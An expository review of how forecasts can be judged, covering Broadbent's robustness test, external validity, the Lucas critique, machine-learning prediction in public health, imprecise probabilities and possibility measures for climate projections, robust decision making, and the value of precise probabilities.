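The philosopher Alex Broadbent has proposed a way to judge a prediction before the outcome is known. Epidemiologists already had a well-known aid for deciding whether one thing causes another, a list of considerations that Austin Bradford Hill published in 1965. Broadbent told The Epidemiology Monitor that philosophers had thought much less about what makes a good prediction. *Epidemiology, risk and causation* (Broadbent, 2011) points out that Hill meant his list to help answer one question, whether anything other than cause and effect would explain the facts equally well, rather than to serve as a set of criteria. To judge a prediction, Broadbent uses a similar question about the future.

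*What could possibly go wrong?* (Broadbent, 2011) recommends that people planning public health measures prefer "robust" predictions where they can get them. Broadbent calls a prediction robust if, on the best knowledge now obtainable, it could not easily be wrong, which is different from agreement between models. To test for robustness, forecasters should ask why the predicted outcome will occur rather than any other. The prediction passes if they can identify the most likely ways other outcomes could come about and explain why the predicted outcome will occur instead.

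Broadbent takes the key words here, "rather than", from Lipton's theory of contrastive explanation, in which people explain a difference between two cases by citing a cause of that difference. Syphilis explains why a patient has paresis rather than being well like his uninfected neighbour, but not why he has paresis when another man with syphilis does not. *Thinking Is Good for You* (Broadbent, 2013), the last chapter of his book on the philosophy of epidemiology, connects this theory with epidemiologists' practice of comparing groups in the hope of learning what causes the differences between them.

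A forecaster can therefore have a true causal story and still fail the test. In March 2020, "the virus spreads through contact" was true, and it explained why New York would need more hospital beds than in a normal spring, but not why the state would need 110,000 beds rather than 19,000.

Fuller and colleagues ask whether people should judge a way of making predictions by how reliable it is, as the accuracy view does, or by how well forecasters can justify it, as Broadbent's test does. The test has obvious weaknesses. It doesn't produce a number, "easily" is vague, and two careful teams may draw up different lists of what could go wrong. A forecaster with little imagination will also find few alternatives to rule out. Broadbent partly deals with this by tying the test to the best knowledge people can obtain, so a forecaster who hasn't looked doesn't pass. But nobody can be sure that a list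 is complete, and a prediction that passes can still turn out false.

### The obesity example

Suppose a health ministry is responsible for 100,000 obese adults, who die at a rate of 12 per 1,000 a year, while similar people of normal weight die at a rate of 10 per 1,000. An analyst multiplies the difference by the population and predicts that bringing everyone down to normal weight will prevent 200 deaths a year. These figures are invented, but the reasoning is common. The death rates may be accurate, and a model that uses them may be good at predicting who will die.

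The analyst has not said how people would lose the weight. Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman warned about this kind of omission in 2008. An exercise programme might prevent more than 200 deaths, because exercise benefits the heart even in people who lose little weight. Taking up smoking can also reduce weight, but it would cause deaths.

We can apply Broadbent's test to the exercise programme. One likely failure is that most people stop attending after a few months. Another is that they lose weight but die at the same rate as before, because the extra deaths were due to something that often accompanies obesity, such as poverty. The ministry might be able to rule out the first with attendance records from similar programmes, and the second with trials in which exercise improved the health of similar people. It could then defend the prediction that deaths will fall, but not the figure of 200,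 because it could not explain why the programme would prevent 200 deaths rather than 50.

Amphetamines, which also reduce weight, fail the test for a different reason. The ministry knows the likely harm, damage to the heart, and has no reason to think it won't happen. With a new drug that patients would take for 20 years but researchers have tried for only one, the ministry may not even know what to worry about.

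The test is strict, and Broadbent says the moral context of public health influenced it. An individual smoker can refuse treatment, but smokers as a group generally can't avoid a public health campaign. If the ministry's prediction is wrong, the people it harms may never have agreed to the risk.

### Why knowing the cause is not enough

Broadbent argues that a ministry needs to know more than what causes what. A study is internally valid when its conclusions hold for the people studied, and externally valid when they also hold for some other group. A study can be right about cause and effect in the first group without its conclusions holding for the second. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright describes this as the gap between showing that a policy works somewhere and showing that it will work "for us".

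*Causation and prediction in epidemiology* (Broadbent, 2015) examines an influential movement that treats a causal effect as the difference between what would happen under one action and under another. Broadbent finds that the movement assumes anyone who knows the causes can predict what would happen under a hypothetical action. Fuller and colleagues, who introduced his paper and others on prediction in medicine, report that he treats prediction as a separate step. Greenland (2012), in *Causal Inference as a Prediction Problem*, takes nearly the opposite view, that causal inference is the task of predicting outcomes under alternative actions. The disagreement is partly about words, because on Greenland's definition, knowing a treatment's effect on a new group includes being able to predict it. But a trial in one group does not give doctors that knowledge about another.

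Another paper in the same collection, by Jonathan Fuller and Luis Flores, describes how doctors are supposed to take a risk or an effect from a study, apply it to a wider population, and then turn it into a probability for one patient. Suppose a treatment lowers the risk of a stroke from 2% to 1% in a trial, and a doctor has a patient whose risk without treatment is 10%. If she assumes that the treatment halves anyone's risk, she would predict a risk of 5% with treatment. If she assumes that it lowers anyone's risk by one percentage point, she would predict 9%. Both predictions use the same causal finding. To choose between them, she needs to know why this patient's risk is so high and whether the treatment acts on that cause.

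Epidemiologists usually carry over the ratio. Fuller's (2014) review, *Philosophy of Epidemiology by A. Broadbent*, reports Broadbent's suspicion that they do so because the ratio looks like a universal physical constant, though there is no good reason to expect it to be the same in every population. Jacob Stegenga, also in the 2015 collection, argues that medical researchers overestimate how well treatments work, partly because of how they extrapolate and what they choose to measure.

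Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie give a general account of the problem in *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012). A cause seldom works alone. A match lights only if it is dry and there is oxygen, and Cartwright and Hardie call such further conditions support factors. In simplified form,

outcome = a + b·x + z,

where *x* is the amount of the policy, *z* stands for other causes, *a* is a constant, and *b* is the size of the policy's effect, which depends on the support factors. A well-run trial estimates the average value of *b* among its participants. If a support factor is missing elsewhere, *b* may be zero there, however good the trial was.

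One of their examples is a nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, which gave advice to mothers and extra food to small children. Malnutrition fell there, but a similar programme in Bangladesh achieved little. In many Bangladeshi households men did the shopping and a mother-in-law decided who ate what, so the programme was advising people who had no control over the food. The planners were right about what had happened in Tamil Nadu, but they described the cause as teaching mothers when it was teaching whoever controls the food.

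This example is a reason to ask for an explanation, but also a reason not to settle for a simple one. It also shows how much work the explanatory view requires. When an effect depends on many support factors that vary unpredictably, as in Northcott's lockdown example, listing them all may be impossible.

### The Lucas critique

A policy can also fail because people change their behaviour in response to it. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that economists could not use the forecasting models of the day to compare policies, because the relations in those models depended on what people expected, and a new policy would change those expectations.

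Suppose that in some country

u = 5 − 0.5(π − πᵉ),

where *u* is unemployment, *π* is inflation and *πᵉ* is the inflation that people expect, all in per cent. Perhaps firms mistake an unexpected rise in prices for stronger demand and hire more workers. For years the central bank has aimed at 2% inflation, everyone has expected 2%, and actual inflation has been sometimes a little higher and sometimes a little lower. An economist who ignores expectations fits a line to the data and gets

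u = 6 − 0.5π.

The line forecasts unemployment perfectly. The government notices that 6% inflation should bring unemployment down to 3%, and tells the bank to aim for 6%. But once people expect 6% inflation, the term in brackets is zero and unemployment goes back to 5%, with inflation three times as high as before.

The economist could not have found the problem by testing the line on held-out data, because people expected 2% in all of those years too. This is a serious difficulty for the accuracy view, since a perfect record under one policy need not be evidence about what will happen under another. To see this, an economist has to know why the relation held.

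But knowing that expectations matter is not enough to forecast well. If people took five years to notice the new target, unemployment could stay below 5% for much of that time, and an economist who assumed they would adjust at once would also be wrong.

### The prediction-intervention gap

In *Machine Learning in Public Health and the Prediction-Intervention Gap*, Grote and Buchholz describe the gap between predicting an outcome and knowing how to change it. Hernán and other critics argue that a purely predictive model can show that a decision is needed but not which one to make. To choose, officials have to answer "what if" questions, which require knowledge of causes.

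Guiding intervention is probably the strongest reason for wanting an explanation. Grote and Buchholz reply that a purely predictive model can guide policy if it keeps most of its accuracy under reasonable changes in the data and people can learn from it when and how to act. One model that comes close to meeting both conditions predicts circulatory failure in intensive care patients with an accuracy of up to 90%. The patients' surroundings and the measuring devices change little, and when the alarm goes off, a doctor already knows which treatments to consider.

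Grote and Buchholz also discuss a distinction that Jon Kleinberg and colleagues drew in 2015. Someone deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether rain dances cause rain. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only a forecast, because everyone knows that umbrellas keep people dry and that carrying one doesn't affect the weather. Grote and Buchholz think machine learning suits decisions like the umbrella one, provided there is plenty of data, a narrowly defined outcome, a known cost for each kind of error, and stable background conditions. They explicitly exclude the spread of a new virus.

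Their main example is a study of heart attacks by Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer (2022). The researchers trained a model on records of 250,000 emergency visits to one hospital to predict the result of an expensive and invasive test. They found that doctors tested many low-risk patients and failed to test many high-risk ones. Health economists had often recommended giving doctors incentives to test less. But doctors who tested less tested both high-risk and low-risk patients less, so the incentives would have reduced wasteful tests but also tests for the patients who most needed them.

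That result is useful, and it did not require an explanation of heart attacks. But the umbrella case and the intensive care model both depend on causal knowledge from outside the model. People already know what umbrellas do, and doctors know how to treat the condition. In the heart attack study, the conclusion about incentives came from comparing staff who tested more with staff who tested less, a comparison the predictive model could not have made alone. Grote and Buchholz admit that it is unclear which policy should replace the incentives, apart from giving doctors the model's predictions.

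They also make the more practical argument that causal methods in public health often need assumptions that nobody can test, or trials that would be too expensive or unethical. Broadbent and Grote (2022) add that researchers may uncover new concepts in epidemiology through machine learning, provided they do not restrict it to causes they already recognise. These are good reasons to build purely predictive models and study their results, but weaker reasons to base a new intervention on one.

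### Warning of failure and allowing others to check

Even when nobody plans to intervene, an explanation can help forecasters see that a forecast is about to fail. Google Flu Trends estimated the number of flu cases from internet searches. When flu was all over the news, healthy people searched for it too, and the estimates were far too high. Anyone who had thought about why searches rose and fell with flu cases could have foreseen this risk.

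The best reply is that forecasters can watch for errors and correct them without knowing the cause. David Lazer and colleagues analysed the failure in 2014 and found that Google's figures became much more accurate when combined with official reports from a few weeks earlier and recalibrated regularly. Bishop and Trout would add that experts who look for reasons to override a formula find too many. This reply is convincing for a weekly forecast, but much less so when the first error would be a disaster or would come to light only after 20 years.

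An explanation also allows other people to check a forecast before the outcome is known. A doctor who had never built a model could have questioned IHME's early ratio of hospital patients to deaths, for example by asking whether hospitals would go on admitting patients so readily. (Whether governments owe citizens an explanation in any case is a separate question.)

Those who favor judging forecasts by accuracy reply that a record is easier to check than a story, and that people are too easily persuaded by stories. Northcott would add that scientists need predictive success before they have reason to believe an explanation. Mullainathan and Obermeyer checked their own model largely in this way, comparing its predictions with what later happened to the patients and looking for the same pattern of testing in national insurance data. They hardly used the usual tools for explaining a model's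 output.

Outcomes like these are the better check when they are available. Otherwise, Douglas's requirement offers some protection against a persuasive story, because the forecaster has to say what else should be observable soon if the explanation is true. A forecaster who can't name anything has given other people very little to check.

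## The case for giving ranges instead of single forecasts

On the robustness view, forecasters should not give a single value, and often not a single probability either, when they have neither a long record on similar questions nor a good explanation of why one outcome should occur rather than another. Climate scientists and philosophers have developed this argument in detail, because climate projections run decades ahead and planners have to act on them long before anyone can score them.

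### When a probability misrepresents what is known

Climate scientists usually express their uncertainty as a probability distribution, which divides a total probability of 1 among the possible outcomes. Sometimes they give only part of one, such as a range of warming that they call "likely". Katzav, Thompson and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the appropriate and inappropriate uses of probability distributions in climate projections and some alternatives* that scientists who do either often overstate how much they know.

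A forecast can involve three kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatoric* uncertainty concerns how events turn out, such as how often a coin lands heads. *Subjective* uncertainty is how confident a person or group actually is in a claim, and *evidential* uncertainty is how strongly the evidence supports it. A precise probability can misrepresent any of them. Average temperatures keep fluctuating over tens of thousands of years instead of settling around a mean, so for some events there may be no stable frequency to report. A scientist may be sure that one rainfall model is better than another but have no particular degree of confidence that either is good. Two plausible models of the tropical Pacific may give 20% and 80% chances of La Niña, a periodic cooling of the ocean there, and a forecaster who announces 50% hides that disagreement.

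People often mistake a count of model runs for a probability. Suppose a weather forecaster runs a model five times, and none of the runs shows rain at 4 p.m. ten days from now. "A 0% chance of rain" would fairly describe the runs, but weather models are not fully reliable that far ahead, and an event organiser who took the figure literally would make no plans for rain.

Climate projections have a subtler form of the same problem. Scientists pool whatever models research centres have built, an "ensemble of opportunity", and turn the spread of results into a probability distribution. Because each centre builds its model as a best guess, the models tend to cluster together, share errors and cover the extremes poorly. In 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, partly corrected for this. It judged the range covering 90% of the models'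 temperature results only "likely", or at least 66% probable, to contain the real outcome, which allowed up to a 34% chance of an outcome outside the range. However, researchers who model the impacts of warming typically take their inputs from inside the range, and so lose the IPCC's correction.

Experts can also make a distribution too narrow without using a model. For example, a panel on sea-level rise might consist entirely of ocean specialists, with nobody who studies how ice sheets melt.

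### Two standards for using probabilities

Katzav and colleagues suggest first checking whether forecasters believe their own distribution. If it comes with so many caveats that they don't believe it, it does not represent their uncertainty. Their belief should also fit the evidence.

Weather forecasters can test their forecasts repeatedly, comparing a great many past probabilities with what happened and making corrections if the probabilities are off. Astronomers who predict the motion of planets also simplify, but they can use an extremely well-confirmed theory of gravity to work out how much each simplification matters.

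Scientists are very confident about the greenhouse effect, but for most climate projections they have no theory for estimating how much a model's errors matter. For example, they don't know how far errors in clouds or ocean currents will distort a model's rainfall projections for a particular region. A good match with past climate is limited evidence that a projection is accurate, because future conditions may differ from past ones and rival models might match the past equally well. Scientists can explore structural error by running models of different forms, but without a theory they don't know how many they would need.

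Katzav and colleagues compare two standards for when forecasters may give a probability distribution. The stricter one, which they prefer, allows a distribution only if repeated testing or a well-confirmed theory supports it. Expert judgement alone is not enough, because experts don't know which possibilities they have missed. The more permissive standard allows forecasters to give experts' best distribution, with a warning that it is unreliable to an unknown degree. The IPCC's practice is closer to this, and Katzav and colleagues accept that climate scientists are unlikely to stop using distributions soon.

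Even the permissive standard requires more than the IPCC currently does, because experts must represent the diversity of opinion in their field, whereas the IPCC concentrates on consensus. The experts must also decide which disagreements to leave out, and the right decision may depend on what users need. Katzav and colleagues also object to the IPCC's habit of attaching "medium" or "high" confidence to a distribution, because these labels suggest that someone can measure how far to trust the distribution.

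### Imprecise probabilities

One alternative is to report a set of probabilities. Suppose that three studies estimate the chance that a flood will break through a town's sea wall in the next 30 years, and get 2%, 8% and 20%. A forecaster who cannot tell which study is best may report all three, or summarise them by the lowest and highest, called the lower and upper probability:

lower P(flood) = 2%, upper P(flood) = 20%.

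The three studies' estimates of the probability of a flood range from 2% to 20%, so their estimates for no flood range from 80% to 98%. The lower probability of an event is always 1 minus the upper probability that it doesn't happen. The average estimate for a flood is 10%, but someone who saw only that number would not know that the highest estimate is ten times the lowest.

In 2007, Jim Hall and colleagues gave a range of probabilities for climate sensitivity, which is how much the Earth would eventually warm if carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubled. Published studies gave different probability distributions for it, partly because they relied on different model structures and expert judgements. Hall's team drew an outer envelope around these distributions instead of merging them into one. For any given amount of warming, the envelope showed the lowest and highest probability that the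 true sensitivity was at or below that amount.

A range shows the disagreement between studies, but it cannot include studies that nobody has done. If all three flood studies ignored the possible collapse of an ice sheet, the chance of a flood could well be more than 20%. Katzav and colleagues therefore regard imprecise probabilities as an improvement that leaves the main problem unsolved.

### Possibility measures

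Their own preference is for statements of what is possible. In possibility theory, each outcome *x* gets a number π(x) between 0 (impossible) and 1 (fully possible), and at least one outcome must get 1. The possibility of a group of outcomes A is that of its most possible member:

Π(A) = the largest π(x) for any x in A.

(If there is no largest value, mathematicians use the least upper bound.) Take these invented figures for sea-level rise by 2100.

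| Rise by 2100 | Possibility |
|---|---|
| Less than 0.5 m | 0.3 |
| 0.5 to 1 m | 1 |
| 1 to 1.5 m | 0.5 |
| More than 1.5 m | 0.2 |

The possibility of a rise of more than 1 metre is 0.5, the larger of 0.5 and 0.2. Probabilities would be added instead, giving 0.7. The possibility of a rise of 1 metre or less is 1, so the two possibilities add up to 1.5. The total can exceed 1 because calling one outcome fully possible does not make the other any less possible.

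Gonéri Le Cozannet and colleagues applied this method to real projections in 2017. The IPCC had judged that, if greenhouse gas emissions stayed very high, sea level was at least 66% likely to rise 0.52 to 0.98 metres by 2100. Le Cozannet's team treated every value in that range as fully possible and gave lower possibilities to values outside it, out to the most extreme estimates available. They used the climate models' results but did not treat agreement between models as evidence of how likely an outcome was.

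Katzav and colleagues think the method especially suits extreme outcomes. Some scientists have used simple models to suggest that Antarctica alone might add more than a metre to sea level by 2100, and others have questioned how seriously to take this. A forecaster who gives it a probability of 1% to 5% claims to know that it is unlikely. If nobody knows that, it is more honest to say that the possibility may or may not be serious. As Katzav and colleagues use the term, forecasters who call an outcome fully possible commit to taking it seriously in decisions. A lower number for its possibility means that it is unclear whether anyone should.

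But the numbers are hard to justify. Katzav and colleagues offer only the rough guide that a possibility's number should be closer to 1 the more realistic the understanding behind it. Someone who doubts that experts can choose between 1% and 5% may also doubt that they can choose between 0.2 and 0.5. Forecasters could avoid this problem by only ranking the possibilities, though Katzav and colleagues knew of no one who had done so in climate science. Forecasters could also read the numbers as upper probabilities, so that 0.5 means "a chance of at most 50%" (belief and plausibility measures give similar bounds). The method is then a form of imprecise probability, though Katzav and colleagues think this reading loses some information about the uncertainty.

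### Shepherd's defence of probability

In *Bringing physical reasoning into statistical practice in climate-change science* (2021), Theodore Shepherd, a climate scientist at the University of Reading, agrees that long-run frequencies often make little sense in a field with only one Earth to study. But he blames the "frequentist" tradition, which treats probabilities as frequencies, rather than probability itself. He regards probability as an extension of logic to claims that are not known to be true or false. On this view, a probability expresses a degree of belief, or expert judgement, so it can apply to a single outcome. He thinks this suits climate science because scientists know a lot about the physics but have little direct data on what they are trying to predict.

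The calculation uses Bayes' theorem:

odds after seeing the data = Bayes factor × odds before.

The Bayes factor, the ratio Northcott used to weigh evidence between two hypotheses, here compares a hypothesis with its denial. One of Shepherd's examples is the apparent slowdown in global warming between 1998 and 2012, which some people took as a sign that warming had stopped. Many researchers tested whether the trend over those years was statistically significant, and small corrections to the data could change the answer. Shepherd says they should have compared the two hypotheses. The data fitted continued warming with natural ups and downs about as well as they fitted an end to warming, so the Bayes factor was about 1. A scientist who had put the odds of continued warming at 99 to 1, because of the physics, should therefore not have changed them.

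This method works well when scientists can list the alternatives, as they could during the slowdown, when warming had either continued or not. Shepherd writes that to calculate how probable the data are if a hypothesis is false, scientists have to consider all the plausible rivals. Katzav and colleagues argue that in much of climate science they can't, because they have no theory that identifies the rivals. For example, rainfall in one region 50 years from now may depend on a process that nobody has thought of. A forecaster could set aside some probability for "something else", but nobody can say how probable the existing data would be if that were true.

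Shepherd also points out that physical theory is much stronger for the planet as a whole than for a single region. Global warming depends mainly on Earth's energy balance, which scientists understand well, while regional changes depend heavily on how the atmosphere circulates. The argument against probabilities is therefore more convincing for local rainfall than for global temperature, although Katzav and colleagues apply it to both.

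In practice, Shepherd and his opponents are closer than this may suggest. In many populated regions, climate models project possibly large changes in rainfall but disagree about whether it will increase or decrease. Shepherd doesn't want scientists to reduce such results to one confident finding. He recommends "storylines", which describe what would happen under different stated assumptions. For an extreme event E, such as a heatwave, and a weather pattern N that favours it, he writes the effect of climate change as

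risk ratio = [P₁(E given N) / P₀(E given N)] × [P₁(N) / P₀(N)],

where P₁ is the probability in today's climate and P₀ the probability in a climate that people had not changed. Suppose that warming has tripled the chance of a heatwave whenever the pattern occurs. If the pattern is as common as before, the risk is three times as high. If it is half as common, the risk is 1.5 times as high, and if it is twice as common, six times. Scientists usually know much more about the effect of warming when the pattern occurs than about how common the pattern has become, so they can present these as separate storylines. Users can then decide how much they believe each one.

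### Choosing with a range of probabilities

An official who receives a range still has to do something. Suppose the town with the sea wall can pay 10 for full protection, which would prevent a loss of 200. A half measure costs 5 and halves the chance of the loss, and doing nothing costs nothing. If *p* is the chance of a flood, the expected costs are

- 200p for doing nothing,
- 5 + 100p for the half measure,
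- 10 for full protection.

All three options cost the same when *p* is 5%. Doing nothing is cheapest when *p* is lower, and full protection is cheapest when it is higher. The range of 2% to 20% includes both cases.

Minimax regret is one rule for choosing anyway. The *regret* of an option, at a given *p*, is its expected cost minus that of the best option. If the chance is 20%, for example, doing nothing has an expected cost of 40 and full protection costs 10, so the regret of doing nothing is 30. The rule is to choose the option whose largest regret across the range is smallest. In this example the largest regret is always at one end of the range, so only the end points need checking. The table applies the rule to two ranges, 2% to 20% and 0.1% to 6%.

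| Option | Regret at 2% | Regret at 20% | Largest regret, 2% to 20% | Regret at 0.1% | Regret at 6% | Largest regret, 0.1% to 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 30 | **30** | 0 | 2 | **2** |
| Half measure | 3 | 15 | **15** | 4.9 | 1 | **4.9** |
| Full protection | 6 | 0 | **6** | 9.8 | 0 | **9.8** |

The town should pay for full protection if the range is 2% to 20% and do nothing if it is 0.1% to 6%, even though a true chance of 4% would lie within both. The choice depends on the end points, which are often the figures forecasters have thought about least. One study with an unusually high estimate can raise the upper end and reverse the decision. Anyone who replaces a single probability with a range therefore has to justify two numbers instead of one.

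A more cautious official might instead choose the option with the lowest expected cost in the worst case. At 6%, the expected costs are 12 for doing nothing, 11 for the half measure and 10 for full protection, so this official would build the full defence even with the lower range. Both rules are ways of making a robust decision, but they can lead to different choices.

### Robust decision making

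The flood example has fixed options and one uncertain number, but real planners can often invent better options and are unsure about many things at once. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper, Steven Bankes and others at RAND, a US research organisation, developed robust decision making for such problems. The procedure is meant for deep uncertainty, in which, according to RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025), the people involved do not know, or do not agree on, how actions, consequences and probabilities are related.

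The idea goes back to a dispute at RAND about simulations of war. After Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, a British task force needed about two months to get there. Sceptics challenged the simulations' supporters to use the time to predict how the war would go. The supporters declined, saying that the models were for "insight" and not prediction. The sceptics wondered what that insight was worth if nobody could trust the models' predictions. The developers of robust decision making later argued that the right test was whether the models could help Britain decide which forces to send, not whether they could predict the war.

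Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, present the procedure as an alternative to describing a best-estimate future. It has five main steps:

1. Planners list their goals, the strategies they could adopt and the things they are uncertain about, and choose a model that connects them.
2. Analysts run each strategy through the model in hundreds or thousands of possible futures.
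3. They search the results for the conditions under which each strategy fails.
4. Planners revise the strategies to cope with those conditions, often by adding measures that start only when a warning sign appears. The analysts then test the new versions.
5. Planners compare the remaining strategies, for example by cost, reliability and regret, and choose between them.

Planners can still use probabilities at the end. Once they know that a strategy fails in a long drought, they can ask how likely such a drought would have to be for another strategy to be better. People who disagree about whether the chance is 10% or 40% may find that both figures lead to the same choice.

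Analysts need to consider many futures because fitting a model to the past may narrow the possibilities very little. In an early study of policies to cut greenhouse gas emissions, Lempert and a colleague varied 30 uncertain inputs to an economic model and kept 1,611 versions that reproduced the historical record from 1950 to 2000. By the middle of the twenty-first century, the projected emissions in these versions differed by up to a factor of ten. A combination of carbon taxes and technology subsidies still did well across the range, and was also the best choice under minimax regret.

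The US Bureau of Reclamation, which manages dams and water in the western states, used the procedure in a 2012 study of the Colorado River. The river supplies nearly 40 million people and more than 4.5 million acres of farmland. Rising demand was straining the supply, and climate models gave different estimates of the river's future flow. The bureau, working with seven states and RAND, combined different river flows, levels of demand and reservoir operating rules into 23,508 futures and simulated each one up to 2060. Two of the main goals were to keep the water in Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, above 1,000 feet in elevation and to deliver enough water from the upper states to the lower ones.

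The existing way of managing the river failed in many of these futures, and the analysts identified the conditions under which it failed. The lower states were at risk if the long-term flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and there was an eight-year drought averaging below 13 million. (An acre-foot is the water needed to cover an acre to a depth of one foot.) Such conditions had already occurred in the historical record. The upper states were at risk from declines in flow that appeared only in climate projections.

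The planners then designed four packages of measures, such as conservation, reuse of waste water and desalination. One package focused on a reliable supply and another on the environment. A third combined the two, and the fourth contained only the measures they shared. Each year in the simulations, a manager checked the reservoirs and the previous five years of flow, and started the next measure on the list when these fell below set levels. The largest package had the greatest potential to prevent shortages. The study also set out the trade-off between cost and reliability, and identified measures that the states could start soon with little risk of regret.

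The states learned from this what to watch for and what to do first, without having to agree on the probability of a long drought. It is harder to know whether they made better decisions than they would have with a conventional forecast, and supporters of robust decision making say its effects need more evaluation. The procedure also cannot protect planners against a future that their model cannot produce. It is less useful when the probabilities are well known or when planners have few options to combine.

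### Are wide ranges uninformative?

Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, warns that searching for predictions can be counterproductive and even dangerous for problems like climate change. An official might answer that a range too wide to act on is no better. A forecast that gives the chance of a flood as 0% to 100%, for example, cannot be wrong but does not help anyone.

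Whether a range is too wide depends on the decision. Suppose a town should pay for full flood protection if the chance of a flood is above 5%. A range of 6% to 90% is enough to decide, but the much narrower range of 4% to 6% is not, because it includes values on both sides of the threshold. A forecaster who knows what the options cost can therefore tell whether more precision would be useful.

Giving no probabilities at all is harder to defend. "A flood is a serious possibility" could be true whether the chance is 0.1% or 20%, but the town should build only if it is 20%. Katzav and colleagues would answer that a forecaster should not invent a probability that nobody knows. That is reasonable, but the town then needs some other way to decide how much to spend.

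### Does every choice imply a probability?

Defenders of probability often argue that officials cannot avoid using it. If the town pays for full protection, it acts as if the chance of a flood were at least 5%, and if it does nothing, it acts as if the chance were at most 5%. A forecaster who declines to give a number leaves the estimate to an official who probably knows less.

The half measure complicates this argument. Doing nothing is cheaper at any probability below 5%, and full protection is cheaper at any probability above it, so an official with a single probability in mind has a reason to choose the half measure only if that probability is exactly 5%. But if the range is 2% to 10%, the largest regrets are 10 for doing nothing, 5 for the half measure and 6 for full protection, so minimax regret favours the half measure. The official is hedging because the probability is uncertain,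 not because of a hidden estimate. People who think a rational agent should always minimise expected cost will call this a mistake, while supporters of ranges will call it a sensible response to not knowing. The objection does show that withholding a probability doesn't make the decision neutral, since the official must still defend the range and the decision rule.

Some sceptics go further and deny that unique events have probabilities. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) trace this view to John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes, and report the counterargument that every event is unique in some way. Whether there are similar cases to learn from depends on the reference class, the set of past cases a forecaster chooses for comparison.

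### The value of precision

Vague forecasts can also mislead. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30% chance of success. In their report to President Kennedy, they called this "a fair chance". Kennedy took the phrase to mean that the odds were good, but the report's author had expected readers to take it to mean "not too good".

Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, measured how much information forecasters lose by being less precise. They used 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 questions from Tetlock and Mellers's Good Judgment Project. They divided the scale from 0% to 100% into a few categories, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its category, and recalculated the Brier scores. With three equal categories, for example, a forecast of 98% becomes 83.3%. If the event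 happens, the penalty rises from 0.0004 to 0.028.

Friedman and colleagues chose the categories to match the language of US intelligence reports. Phrases such as "we assess" indicate little more than that something is probably true, so they correspond to two categories. Low, moderate and high confidence correspond to three, and official lists of terms such as "unlikely" and "almost certain" have seven. The table shows the mean and median increase in the Brier penalty across questions.

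| Categories | All forecasters, mean | All forecasters, median | Superforecasters, mean | Superforecasters, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 31.4% | 22.1% | 562.0% | 141.7% |
| Three | 11.8% | 7.3% | 236.1% | 54.7% |
| Seven, equal | 1.9% | 1.2% | 40.4% | 10.2% |
| Seven, official 2015 version | 0.7% | 0.9% | 6.1% | 1.7% |

The percentages for superforecasters are so large partly because their original penalties were very small. For forecasters as a whole, rounding to seven categories lost little information, but rounding to two or three lost a lot. Rounding slightly improved ordinary forecasters' typical score when it made probabilities close to 0% or 100% less extreme. But the best forecasters lost accuracy across the whole scale, and the average superforecaster could reliably distinguish about 11 levels of probability. Once the researchers allowed for overall accuracy, precise forecasting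 did not depend on education or skill with numbers. Working in a team and an hour of training both improved it. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, Friedman has noted that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events.

The result from Friedman and colleagues is strong evidence against the claim that world politics is too complicated for numerical probabilities, but weaker evidence against imprecise probabilities. They replaced each probability category with its midpoint, assuming the true figure was equally likely to be anywhere inside it. A forecaster who reports 2% to 20% because three studies disagree does not assume this and has not discarded a more precise belief.

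The tournament forecasts also meet the stricter standard of Katzav and colleagues, because the researchers could test them repeatedly against outcomes. So one can consistently want exact probabilities for next month's election and a range for sea level in 2100. On average, people made their forecasts 76 days before the question closed. Friedman and colleagues found similar benefits from precision at the shorter and longer horizons in their data, but none of their forecasts ran for several years. Their results therefore cannot show whether "8%" would be a better forecast than "2% to 20%" for a flood in the next 30 years.

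## Does knowing the causes make forecasts more accurate?

Supporters of the explanatory view expect people who know the causes of an outcome to forecast it better, at least when conditions change. Supporters of the accuracy view would rather look at the record, which researchers can examine by comparing models that represent the causes with models that don't. A model with the right causes can still forecast worse than one without them.

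### Why a true model can forecast worse

Shmueli divides the expected squared error of a forecast into three parts:

expected prediction error = irreducible noise + bias² + estimation variance.

Irreducible noise is the error that would remain even if the model had the right form and the right parameter values. Bias is the error from giving the model the wrong form, for example by leaving out a cause. Estimation variance is the error from estimating the parameters on a limited sample, since another sample would have given different values. Someone testing a theory mainly wants to avoid bias, but a forecaster wants the smallest total error and may accept some bias to reduce variance.

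Suppose that *x* really is a cause of *y*, and that

y = βx + noise,

where the noise averages zero and has variance σ². A forecaster estimates β from past cases by the usual method of least squares. The variance of her estimate is σ²/Σx², where Σx² is the sum of the squared values of *x* in those cases. She can then forecast a new case, with value x₀, in two ways.

- If she keeps *x* in the model, the bias is zero and the estimation variance is x₀²σ²/Σx².
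- If she drops *x* and always forecasts zero, the squared bias is β²x₀² and the estimation variance is zero.

Dropping the true cause therefore gives a lower expected error whenever

β²Σx² < σ².

With β = 1, Σx² = 50 and σ² = 100, the left side is 50 and the right side is 100, so she should drop it. For a new case with x₀ = 2, the true model has an expected error of 100 + 0 + 8 = 108, and the false one has 100 + 4 + 0 = 104. With four times as much data (Σx² = 200), the true model's expected error would fall to 102, below the false model's 104.

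The true model is less accurate in the first case only because the forecaster has too little data to estimate β well. Someone who already knew from theory or earlier experiments that β was 1 would have an expected error of 100, lower than that of either model. Causal knowledge therefore improves forecasts more when it includes the size of the effect, as when a physicist uses the known strength of gravity to predict how a ball will fall.

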